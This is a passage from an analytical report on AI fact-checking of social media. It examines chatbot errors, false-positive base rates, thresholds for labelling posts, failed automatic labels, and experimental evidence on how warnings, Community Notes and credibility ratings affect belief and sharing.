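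AI verdicts on pictures and video have improved less clearly. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (August 2025) described at least ten misleading clips, including supposed war footage, that Google's image search had failed to recognise as misleading. The charity picked clips it had already debunked, so this too was a set of hard cases. A year later, its trial found other models making similar mistakes. DFRLab's 31% figure is for a June 2025 version of Grok that X has since replaced, but in 2026 Grok 4 was still mistaking fires elsewhere for missile strikes on Tel Aviv. Such errors affect a growing part of a fact-checker's work, because AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

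### Three causes of error

An AI may misjudge the evidence it has, fail to reach evidence that exists, or give a verdict before anyone has reliable evidence. Better models can fix much of the first problem, only part of the second, and almost none of the third, though they can learn to indicate that the answer is not yet known.

Full Fact's two rounds of questions help distinguish these causes. On five of the 33 errors, at least one model repeated its mistake after Full Fact published the answer. Missing evidence is a poor explanation for those five, unless the model's search didn't find the article. In many of the other cases, the models corrected themselves, often citing Full Fact, which suggests that missing evidence was at least part of the problem. But a fact-check gives an AI the conclusion as well as the evidence, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the AI could have worked it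 out alone.

Some wrong verdicts come from weak reasoning. In June 2025, Grok judged an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv to be real, citing accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports established that strikes had taken place, but Grok didn't check whether they were about the same footage. Newer models make fewer errors like this. Caulfield's agent, for example, compared details within each picture and traced earlier copies. Running a check several times also helps when answers change from one try to the next, though it can't fix an error that a model makes every time. A model can also misread the picture itself. Grok misread the text in the airport video, which helped lead it to the wrong airport.

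A model can't examine a video it can't open, however well it reasons, and some official websites block AI systems, as the researcher Renée DiResta has described. Search doesn't solve the problem by itself. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on PolitiFact's ratings and concluded, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, that the models needed selected, reliable material even when they could reason at length and search the web.

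Search can also bring in bad sources. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then added a false story about King Charles and cited the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact debunks. Models differ in how well they avoid this. *Assessing Web Search* (Vykopal et al., 2026) examined the sources that four chatbots cited for 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o, now an old model, more often cited unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

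Better models can learn to pick better sources, but platforms and publishers control access to them. A platform holds the original file, the time of each upload and any earlier copies on its own servers. It could give all of this to its AI, whereas an outside chatbot might get only a link. It could also require the AI to name its sources, so that people can see where an error came from. Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest cited nothing.

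The false claim that chatbots repeated most often in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit was that a flight showed China sending a military plane to Iran. NewsGuard attributes such errors to chatbots answering before there is accurate reporting for them to find. When a Community Note appeared on the airport video, Grok began citing it within about a minute. It used the note 67 times to call the video inauthentic, but still called the footage real in some replies. For most users who asked Grok about the video, the quality of the answer depended on whether they asked before or after people had added the note.

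A claim that no fact-checker has covered may still be possible to check, so this cause accounts for fewer errors than it appears to. Of the 27 errors about pictures and video in Full Fact's list, about half involved existing material with a false description, such as the Saudi fire, a scene from an Egyptian television series, or a religious procession in Poland that a model took for a protest in Southampton. An AI with a good enough image search could have found many of the originals. The rest involved fake or edited images, which sometimes contain visible mistakes or a hidden watermark.

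That leaves claims about new events for which there is no earlier footage, no official statement and no witness anyone has had time to question. A chatbot should answer that it cannot verify these claims, as Grok did with the one about the Iranian general. Companies can make their models give that answer more often, but they would have to accept more unanswered questions. Between NewsGuard's June and August 2025 audits, the share of questions that chatbots left unanswered fell from 12% to zero.

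## False positives when most posts are not false

An AI can judge most posts correctly and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. This can happen when accurate posts greatly outnumber misleading ones, because even a low error rate on accurate posts can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### From error rates to wrong flags

Suppose an AI checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 20,000 (2%) are misleading. It catches 90% of the misleading posts and clears 95% of the accurate ones. It flags 18,000 misleading posts and 49,000 accurate ones (5% of 980,000). If the platform labeled every flagged post "false", nearly three in four labels would be wrong, even though the AI judged about 95% of all posts correctly.

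Catching more of the misleading posts hardly helps, because even if the AI caught all 20,000, only 29% of its flags would be right. It would help much more to reduce the number of accurate posts it flags. If the AI caught the same share of misleading posts as now but cleared 99.5% of accurate posts instead of 95%, it would wrongly flag 4,900 posts, and 79% of its flags would be right.

The platform could also give the AI fewer accurate posts to check by having it check only posts that users report. Suppose users report 50,000 posts, of which 10,000 (20%) are misleading. At the original error rates, the AI flags 9,000 misleading posts and 2,000 accurate ones, so 82% of its flags are right. But it would miss the 10,000 misleading posts that nobody reported.

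The error rates might change too. Accurate posts that users report are probably harder to judge than average, like the Kuwaiti newspaper's correct post of the hospital clip. If the AI cleared only 85% of the reported accurate posts, 60% of its flags would be right. People can also deliberately report an opponent's accurate posts.

The share of false posts is higher still among those that users ask Grok about. Grok rated about half of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample false, and at the original error rates 95% of "false" verdicts on such posts would be right. Volume and speed were reasons to check every post unprompted, but this higher share is a reason to answer people who ask instead.

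### Measured base rates

The 2% in this example is an assumption. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports measured rates for six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers judged random samples of about 500 posts per platform and country, mostly from October 2025. Posts with more views were more likely to be sampled, so the rates reflect what people see.

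The last two columns apply the error rates from the example, with the AI always catching 90% of misleading posts.

| Platform | Share misleading (95% interval) | Flags that are right if the AI clears 95% of accurate posts | If it clears 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 15% | 65% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 60% | 94% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 68% | 96% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 72% | 96% |
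| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 76% | 97% |
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 86% | 98% |

These figures are much better than 27% for every platform except LinkedIn, but they don't describe whole feeds. The researchers searched for posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and half of their keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. They also excluded posts about sport, entertainment and other irrelevant subjects. If a tenth of what people see on X were posts like the ones they kept and everything else were accurate, X's base rate would be about 1.1%, and at the original error rates only 16% of flags would be right. A platform would do better to have its AI first pick out posts on contentious subjects and then check only those.

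The rates also leave out "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without saying anything plainly false. Whether an AI would be wrong to flag these posts depends on the definition of "misleading".

Showing that an AI clears 99.5% of accurate posts would take thousands of test posts, just as measuring how often Caulfield's agent errs would take more than his 82 photos. The test would also need human judges who make fewer mistakes than the AI. Science Feedback's fact-checkers agreed on a post's category 85% of the time, although many of their disagreements were over whether a post was credible or unverifiable, and neither label would lead to a flag.

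### How sure an AI should be before it flags a post

How often a flag needs to be right depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a post is misleading. C_fp is the harm of flagging an accurate post, and C_fn is the harm from an unflagged misleading post that a flag would have prevented. Flagging a post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, while leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_fn. The platform should flag the post when leaving it alone costs more:

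p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If discrediting an accurate post is four times as bad as missing a misleading one, the threshold is 80%. In the first example, where 27% of flags were right, labelling all 67,000 posts would do more good than harm only if a false positive were less than about 37% as bad as a false negative.

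A context panel usually sways readers less than a "false" label does, whether the flag is right or wrong. A lower threshold for panels is therefore justified only if they reduce the harm of a wrong flag by a larger proportion than they reduce the benefit of a correct one. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Response | Harm if the post is accurate (C_fp) | Harm prevented if it is misleading (C_fn) | Threshold |
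|---|---|---|---|
| "False" label | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Context panel | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The expected net benefit is 3p − 9(1 − p) for the label and p − (1 − p) for the panel. The two are equal when p is 80%. On these numbers, the platform should leave a post alone when p is below 50%, add a panel when it is between 50% and 80%, and use the label only when it is above 80%. Between 75% and 80%, the label would be better than nothing but worse than the panel.

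False positives are a good reason for a platform to use both signals and verdicts, with signals for doubtful posts and verdicts for those the AI can classify with near certainty. The harm from an error also varies from post to post. Missing a false claim that a polling station has closed could keep people from voting, while labeling a genuine flood warning "false" could lead to deaths.

The rule works only if the AI's probabilities are accurate. A platform can test them by taking past posts that the AI rated 80% likely to be misleading and having people check whether about 80% of them were. The test posts must come from the same pool of posts that the AI will rate, because the chance that a flagged post is misleading depends on the pool. With the error rates in the example, that chance is 82% for a post that users reported but only 27% for a post from the whole feed.

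### Automatic labels that went wrong

On 15 April 2019, news outlets streamed the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris live on YouTube. YouTube showed an encyclopedia passage about the September 11 attacks below several of the streams. It had introduced these panels a year earlier to counter conspiracy theories. According to Bergen (2019), in *YouTube Served Notre-Dame Livestreams With Text About 9/11 Terrorism Attacks*, its software mistook the smoke in Paris for footage from 2001. YouTube soon turned off the panels on streams of the fire, and a spokesperson said that its systems "sometimes make the wrong call" (Kozlowska, *YouTube's algorithm mistakenly showed information about 9/11*). The same panel had already appeared under videos of a rocket launch, a fire in San Francisco and 1970s New York at Christmas (Benton, 2019, *Could those information boxes under YouTube conspiracy videos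 add legitimacy*).

YouTube's panel contained no verdict on the Notre Dame fire, but viewers could easily have wondered why YouTube was connecting the fire with terrorism. Axios' *YouTube's bogus Notre Dame-9/11 connection* (2019) suggested that the panel had arguably promoted conspiracy theories.

In June 2020, Twitter's software put a COVID-19 misinformation label on posts containing the words "5G", "oxygen" and "frequency", regardless of what the posts said. The label linked to a page headed "No, 5G isn't causing coronavirus". Users made a game of triggering it, and one wrote that 5G could be used to stream Oxygen, a television channel. Twitter apologised, but a spokeswoman said the company had prioritised over-labelling to err on the side of caution, according to Gizmodo.

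Under the rule, Twitter had chosen a low threshold. This makes sense if each wrong label does very little harm, as was probably true of a label on a joke about scuba diving. But the rule treats each post separately, whereas the harm from wrong labels can build up. A user who has seen the label on a dozen jokes has less reason to take it seriously on a post that actually blames 5G for the virus. The researcher Wasim Ahmed also warned that the mistakes could "raise the profile" of the conspiracy theory, Business Insider reported.

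Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024, and photographers soon found the label on real photographs. One picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul got it after someone removed a speck of dust with an AI tool in Photoshop, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* quotes Meta as saying that retouching tools had included "industry standard indicators" of AI use in the content, which triggered the label. AI had played a part in the picture of the tower, but anyone reading "Made with AI" would probably conclude that the whole picture was artificial.

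Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", according to its Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. In September 2024, it moved the label for content that AI had only edited into the post's menu, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Since few readers will open the menu, the move reduces the harm to a photographer who removed a speck of dust, but it also makes the label less useful when someone has used AI to add a weapon to a real photograph.

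gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reports that Instagram was again putting an "AI Content" label on pictures after ordinary edits, such as removing the background in the design program Canva, while missing AI-generated pictures.

Detectors that look for hidden watermarks have also made mistakes. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Google's Gemini chatbot gave contradictory answers about whether a video carried the SynthID watermark. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) reports that under certain conditions Gemini consistently gave both false positives and false negatives within a single chat. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this, and Google updated the detector after the investigation. This is strong evidence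 of a fault, though the politicians had an obvious interest in saying their pictures were real.

Detectors that look for visual signs of AI have a different weakness, because some real pictures also show those signs. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, which makes such a detector, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all make a real picture look artificial, and that news pictures from conflict zones "can often contain several of these qualities". A detector with a low average false positive rate could therefore have a high rate on genuine war photographs, where mistakes are among the most damaging.

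On 2 December 2026, Meta said it would limit the reach of realistic AI-generated content that creators had not labelled. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that creators can get their posts recommended again by declaring that they used AI or by requesting a review. Minimally edited images need no label. But a photographer whose real picture is wrongly detected could be tempted to call it AI-generated if that is quicker than waiting for the review, and the picture would then carry a false label that the photographer had confirmed. Because limited reach is a heavier penalty than a label, Meta should require more certainty before imposing it.

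These cases show several ways automatic labels can fail, but not how often they fail, because journalists rarely report on correct labels.

### When warnings make people doubt accurate posts

Labeling an accurate post as false makes readers doubt it, as DeVerna and colleagues found when an AI marked true headlines as false. Correct warnings may also make readers more suspicious of accurate posts in general.

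In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Everyone outside the control group saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. All participants then rated three true statements and two false ones from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate").

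In the United States, fact-checks that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered ratings of the false statements by 0.35 points and of the true ones by 0.11. Fact-checks that emphasised the claim itself had no significant effect on ratings of true statements there. In Poland, fact-checks that emphasised the claim lowered ratings of true statements by 0.16 points, while those that emphasised who had made it had no significant effect on them, so neither design reliably avoided lowering ratings of true statements. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a significant effect on ratings of either kind of statement.

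Both kinds of fact-check still improved discernment in the United States. But the discernment measure weights true and false items equally, however many of each a person sees. Hoes and colleagues argue that because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, a small loss of belief in true news could outweigh a larger loss of belief in false news.

Their American results allow a rough calculation. If a point of lost belief does as much harm for a true statement as it does good for a false one, fact-checks that name the source are worthwhile only when the share of false items in what a person sees is above

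0.106 / (0.106 + 0.352) = 23%

This applies the threshold rule to a whole feed. Of the six platforms that Science Feedback measured, only TikTok is above 23%, and only on contentious topics. But the effect on true statements could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.20 points, so the break-even share could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

The experiment is better evidence that the spillover exists than that it matters much on a platform. In the United States, all the effects had disappeared a week later. Participants saw two posts about misinformation at the top of a mock feed, whereas a real label appears on one post among hundreds. But people on a platform might see such labels every day, and the experiment can't show whether their suspicion would then build up or they would stop noticing the labels. Hoes and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2024) adds the study's funding from Meta, Facebook's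 owner, to the declaration of competing interests.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels can also make people trust unlabeled posts more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. The increase for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the decrease for tagged ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline.

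Some of this extra trust is rational. Suppose 20% of posts are false, and the platform labels half of the false ones and none of the accurate ones. Of 100 posts, 10 carry a label, and 10 of the other 90 are false. A post without a label is therefore false 11% of the time instead of 20%, and a reader should trust it more than before. In general, if p is the share of posts that are false and c is the share of false posts that the platform labels, an unlabelled post is false with probability

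p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The extra trust is a mistake when readers overestimate the share of false posts that the platform labels. If it labels only 5% of them, an unlabelled post has a 19% chance of being false, but a reader who assumes it labels half will estimate the chance at 11%.

Current labels catch so few false posts that a missing label is almost no evidence that a post is accurate. If half of the posts people ask Grok about are false, and Community Notes appear on 7% of the false posts and none of the accurate ones, a post without a note has about a 48% chance of being false. A missing note is even weaker evidence when the post is too new to have one.

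Labels that mark content as AI-generated are also often missing. Science Feedback found that only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. On TikTok, AI-generated content made up 24% of the misinformation it identified. If the 16.5% rate holds on TikTok, about 21% of the misleading videos without a label are AI-generated.

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Half of the headlines were false, and one group saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false ones. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. The group that saw stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the false headlines without stamps. The researchers had told this group that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and that true ones would get no stamp. Only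 four of the twenty unstamped headlines each person in this group saw were false, so it was reasonable to trust unstamped headlines more.

Overall, the stamps still reduced willingness to share false headlines, from 29.8% to about 21% averaged over stamped and unstamped ones. If people had reacted the same way with fewer stamps, the researchers would have needed to stamp about 32% of the false headlines to avoid increasing the sharing of false news. Readers who knew coverage was low should trust unstamped headlines less than this group did, but a platform's users seldom know how much it checks.

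Supporters of AI verdicts can also argue for checking every post because readers could then reasonably trust the posts without a flag. In the example with a million posts, the AI misses 2,000 misleading posts and correctly clears 931,000 accurate ones, so only 0.2% of the posts without a flag are misleading. But the AI achieves this by wrongly flagging 49,000 accurate posts.

A third group in the experiment also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. The stamps made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines, and people were slightly less willing to share those than if there had been no stamps. An AI could easily add "true" labels, but if it labeled every post it cleared, it would endorse the 2,000 misleading posts it had missed. Marking unchecked posts as "not checked" would also make clear what a missing verdict means, without endorsing any post.

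## How labels, notes and source ratings change what readers believe and share

Correct labels make people less likely to believe and share false posts, even if they distrust whoever issued the label. The effects are moderate, though, and the experiments used only correct labels, which no platform can guarantee.

### Warnings from fact-checkers

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw none. In ten experiments, participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and in the other eleven they said how likely they were to share them.

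The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are proportional cuts, so if 30 in 100 readers would believe a false headline without a warning, about 22 would believe it with one.

Martel and Rand also measured trust in fact-checkers with eight questions. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider among people who knew more about the news and thought more analytically, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). But even among the participants who distrusted fact-checkers most, warnings reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

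People may share different things on a platform than they say they would in an experiment. According to Meta's data from real use, cited in Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a false post change their minds when a warning tells them that a fact-checker has found it untrue. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the interruption, since some of these users might have stopped at any message that asked them to confirm.

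### Whether it matters who issues the warning

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports a May 2023 experiment in which 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw eight posts, four of them false. One group saw no warnings. For the other groups, the false posts carried a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. The experiment took place nearly two years before X launched Grok's account.

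In a March 2022 survey reported in Jia and Lee (2024), *Journalistic interventions matter*, 1,003 Americans looked at an example of a fact-checking label, then rated how effective such labels would be from different sources and how confident they were in them. The survey asked about "algorithms" rather than AI.

| Source of the label | Fall in trust in false posts (Horne, scale from -1 to 1) | Fall in willingness to share them (Horne, same scale) | Rated effectiveness (Jia and Lee, 1 to 7) |
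|---|---|---|---|
| AI or algorithms | 0.144 | 0.064 | 4.02 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.070 | 4.24 |
| Other users | 0.111 | 0.044 | 3.88 |
| The platform | 0.100 | 0.069 | not asked |
| News media | not tested | not tested | 4.12 |

People rated fact-checkers' labels significantly higher than algorithms' labels. In Horne's experiment, however, AI warnings reduced trust in false posts slightly more than fact-checkers' warnings did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. AI warnings also reduced trust more than warnings from the platform or other users, but those differences were no longer significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. AI warnings were no better than fact-checkers' warnings at reducing sharing.

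Among participants who distrusted news organisations, who made up at least half of the sample, AI warnings had more than twice the effect of warnings from fact-checkers or other users. Warnings from the platform had no significant effect on trust in this group. One participant wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media". Among people who trusted news organisations, AI warnings worked no better than the others.

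Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found something similar after showing 1,450 Republicans an imitation social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Without a label, participants reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of the posts. Taken together, the labels reduced engagement with false posts by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels reduced it most, and reliably more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. However, a comment disputing a false post also counts as engagement, so some of the engagement the labels prevented may have been criticism.

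Both results differ from a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, in which AI warnings were the least effective of four kinds and made Republicans more likely to share false stories. Hegemann suggests that the spread of generative AI may explain the change, and that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. If so, the advantage could disappear once people see more of AI's mistakes, as Horne warns. A label that names a product may also work differently from a generic "AI" label, since reactions to Grok's verdicts split along party lines.

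### Why people respond to labels they say they distrust

People in the survey compared sources in general, but those in the experiments judged specific headlines, with the warning as one clue to whether a headline was true. A person with a low opinion of fact-checkers can still use that clue.

Martel and Rand offer five explanations, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises. People may accept that one headline is false without changing their general view of fact-checkers. They may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers because their party's leaders do, without feeling it very strongly. Others may respect fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose what to check. A warning may also make people look harder at a headline and notice other signs that it is false.

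Reputation probably plays some part, because warnings reduced sharing more than belief among the most distrustful participants, whereas in the whole sample they reduced belief slightly more than sharing. A warning from any source can also make people look again, which would explain why the differences between Horne's four sources were small.

What people say about trust still matters, because a platform needs users to accept its system as well as respond to individual labels. In a study by Martel and colleagues that Glauser describes, both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to ordinary people as fact-checkers. But they could trust a jury of ordinary people at least as much as experts if it was large, politically balanced and had discussed the question. This supports the legitimacy argument for notes that people with opposing views approve, but it doesn't show that such notes change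 more minds.

### Notes on X and how far posts spread

Once a Community Note appears on a post, people repost it much less. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. They compared each noted post with a group of posts whose proposed notes never became public, weighted so that the group's combined views, likes, replies and reposts matched the noted post's until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the gap that opened afterwards.

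In the 48 hours after they appeared, notes reduced new reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by only 11.6%, so about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared.

| When the note appeared | Reposts prevented per post | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours after the post | 673 | 49.6% | 24.9% |
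| 12 to 23 hours | 285 | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 95 | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| After 47 hours | 2 | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes that took more than 47 hours to appear increased the growth in views by 13.6% and in replies by 27%, perhaps by drawing attention to posts that people had stopped looking at.

These figures strengthen the case for AI verdicts based on speed. If a label appeared almost immediately and halved the reposts that followed, it would prevent about half of all reposts, compared with a quarter for the fastest group of notes. But this assumes readers would respond to an AI's label as they do to a note that raters with different views have approved. The posts that got fast notes may also have been the easiest to refute.

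Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) estimated a larger effect in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. Using data on 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, they compared posts that received public notes with similar posts that did not, before and after the notes appeared. Notes reduced subsequent reposts by 62.0% on average. The longer study period seems to explain much of the difference from the other study, because the effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first month to about 70% after 21 months. The two studies' estimates are close for the months they both cover.

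Authors also deleted posts with public notes more often (17.3%) than those without (9.8%), and a note was estimated to double the odds of deletion.

Neither study can show what readers believed, since someone may stop reposting a claim to avoid embarrassment but still believe it. Slaughter and colleagues also found somewhat larger reductions for notes in simple language and for notes about altered media. That would favor using AI to draft plain corrections of old or edited footage, but they caution that these patterns may have other causes.

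Notes do not seem to make the people who receive them more careful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, or before and after a matching date for accounts without a note. A first note changed the number of original posts by -0.1% (plausible range -2.7% to +2.6%). The researchers also used a GPT model to estimate how misleading each account's earlier posts were. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts then published 10.2% more posts than they otherwise would have, and there were signs that they published more misleading ones too. A platform therefore has to keep correcting the same accounts, which is easier for software than for volunteers.

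### Signals that leave the verdict to readers

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested outlet ratings by encouraging a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension in the summer of 2020. The extension puts a shield beside links in search results and social media feeds, green for news sites that NewsGuard's journalists consider reliable and red for those they consider unreliable. Readers can click the shield to see the reasons.

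The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing records for 968 of them. After three to four weeks, the shields had not measurably changed which news sites people visited, whether they believed popular false claims about COVID-19 and Black Lives Matter, or how much they trusted the media. The study was large enough to rule out anything but very small average effects.

But most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the average site they visited scored 87.6 out of 100. Among the tenth with the least reliable reading habits, the average score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free ratings ended. Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. The experiment is also a weak test of a panel that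 shows evidence about a particular claim, because a shield shows only the outlet's rating.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that searching online to check misinformation can make people more likely to believe it, a more worrying result for anyone who wants readers to judge for themselves. In five experiments, people assessed popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to establish which were false or misleading.

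In one experiment, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before judging an article. This made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, an increase from about 30% to 36%. In another, people judged an article, searched online, then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

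The result was similar for false articles about COVID-19, and for articles that people checked three to six months after publication, when fact-checks should have been easier to find. In the last experiment, a browser plug-in recorded what Google showed each person. The harm was concentrated among people whose search results came from low-quality sites. False stories often use distinctive phrases, and searching for them leads to other sites repeating the story. The researchers call this a "data void".

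Three of the five experiments asked the same people to judge stories before and after searching, with no comparison group that judged twice without searching. Some people may have changed their answers because the researchers asked them to think again. However, the two experiments with separate groups also found that searching increased belief in false stories, so being asked again can't explain the whole effect.

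Not every study agrees. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. This study was much smaller and asked the same people twice. But the two findings are compatible if the effect of searching depends on what is available to find, since people will probably find a refutation of a well-known myth but may find only copies of a story invented yesterday.

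This is strong evidence against responding to a doubtful post only by advising readers to look it up. It is weaker evidence against AI that supplies context, because the AI would do the searching and could leave out low-quality sites. For the hospital clip, a reader who searched for the words in the false caption might find ten more copies of it, while an AI that searched for the picture could find the footage from Kuwait. But an AI that encountered the same data void would present the copies as evidence.

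A platform can also remind people to think about accuracy without telling them anything about a post. Glauser describes a study in which Lin and colleagues showed such reminders as adverts to 33 million Facebook users. Among users who had previously shared misinformation, the adverts reduced further sharing of it by 2.6%, though the researchers measured this for only an hour after each advert. On Twitter, where they followed people for days or weeks, the reduction was up to 6.3%. These effects are small compared with those of warnings in experiments, but the adverts worked on real platforms. They also don't require anyone to check posts and can't label an accurate post as false.

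### The same note with and without a verdict

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, come closest to comparing verdicts with context. They showed 1,810 Americans 18 misleading posts and 18 accurate ones. One group saw only the posts. For the others, every misleading post carried either an expert flag calling it misleading, the same kind of flag from other users, or a real Community Note explaining what was wrong.

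People trusted the notes most, giving them an average of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for experts' flags and 0.57 for users' flags. Since people trusted users' flags slightly less than experts' flags, the notes' advantage must have come mainly from their explanations rather than from who wrote them. But people who said they seldom relied on fact-checks trusted notes no more than experts' flags.

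Drolsbach and colleagues then showed 675 other people the same notes, with and without an explicit flag above the text. The last row of the table is an estimate that combines results from two groups of people, adding the effect of that flag to the effect of the notes in the main experiment. All figures are percentage-point changes compared with seeing no fact-checks.

| What misleading posts carried | Misleading posts seem more misleading by | Accurate posts seem less misleading by | Average improvement |
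|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' flag | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Users' flag | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Note | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Note and users' flag | 11.6 | 4.6 | 8.1 |

Notes without a flag made people doubt misleading posts more than experts' flags did, but they did less to reassure people about accurate posts, which had neither. The overall difference between notes and flags was not significant, so people's higher trust in the notes brought little or no improvement in their judgment. This is another case in which the trust people report is a poor guide to how well a label works.

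The explanation's effect depended on the politics of the misleading post. Compared with an expert's flag, a note made politically neutral posts seem more misleading by about 4.5 points among both Trump and Biden supporters. For posts that suited people's own politics, the increase was 4.5 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Biden supporters. For posts that favoured the other side, a note made no significant difference, probably because people already tended to doubt them.

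Adding a flag to a note improved people's judgments by about 1.7 points on average, and adding a note to a flag from users improved them by about 2.5. Judgments were best when people saw both. The flag did not change average trust in the notes, but trust fell by 2.6 points among Biden supporters and rose by 2.5 among Trump supporters. This does not fit well with the view that explicit verdicts mainly put off people on the right, who tend to distrust fact-checkers.

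These results support showing a verdict with its reasons when the verdict is certain to be correct. They don't settle whether an AI should give only evidence, because even the notes without a flag explained why the post was misleading. Readers of those notes already knew the conclusion, so the flag only made it more prominent. A panel showing only the Kuwaiti footage would leave more for readers to work out, so adding a verdict might make a larger difference.

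*When AI fact-checks false short-form health videos* (2025) tests a different comparison, between AI and human fact-checkers such as platform administrators. To isolate the effect of a verdict, researchers would need to give every group the same evidence but show a verdict to only some of them. They would also need to include both posts like the hospital clip, where the evidence makes the conclusion nearly obvious, and posts like Senator Klobuchar's claim about hospital beds, where readers could reasonably reach different conclusions.

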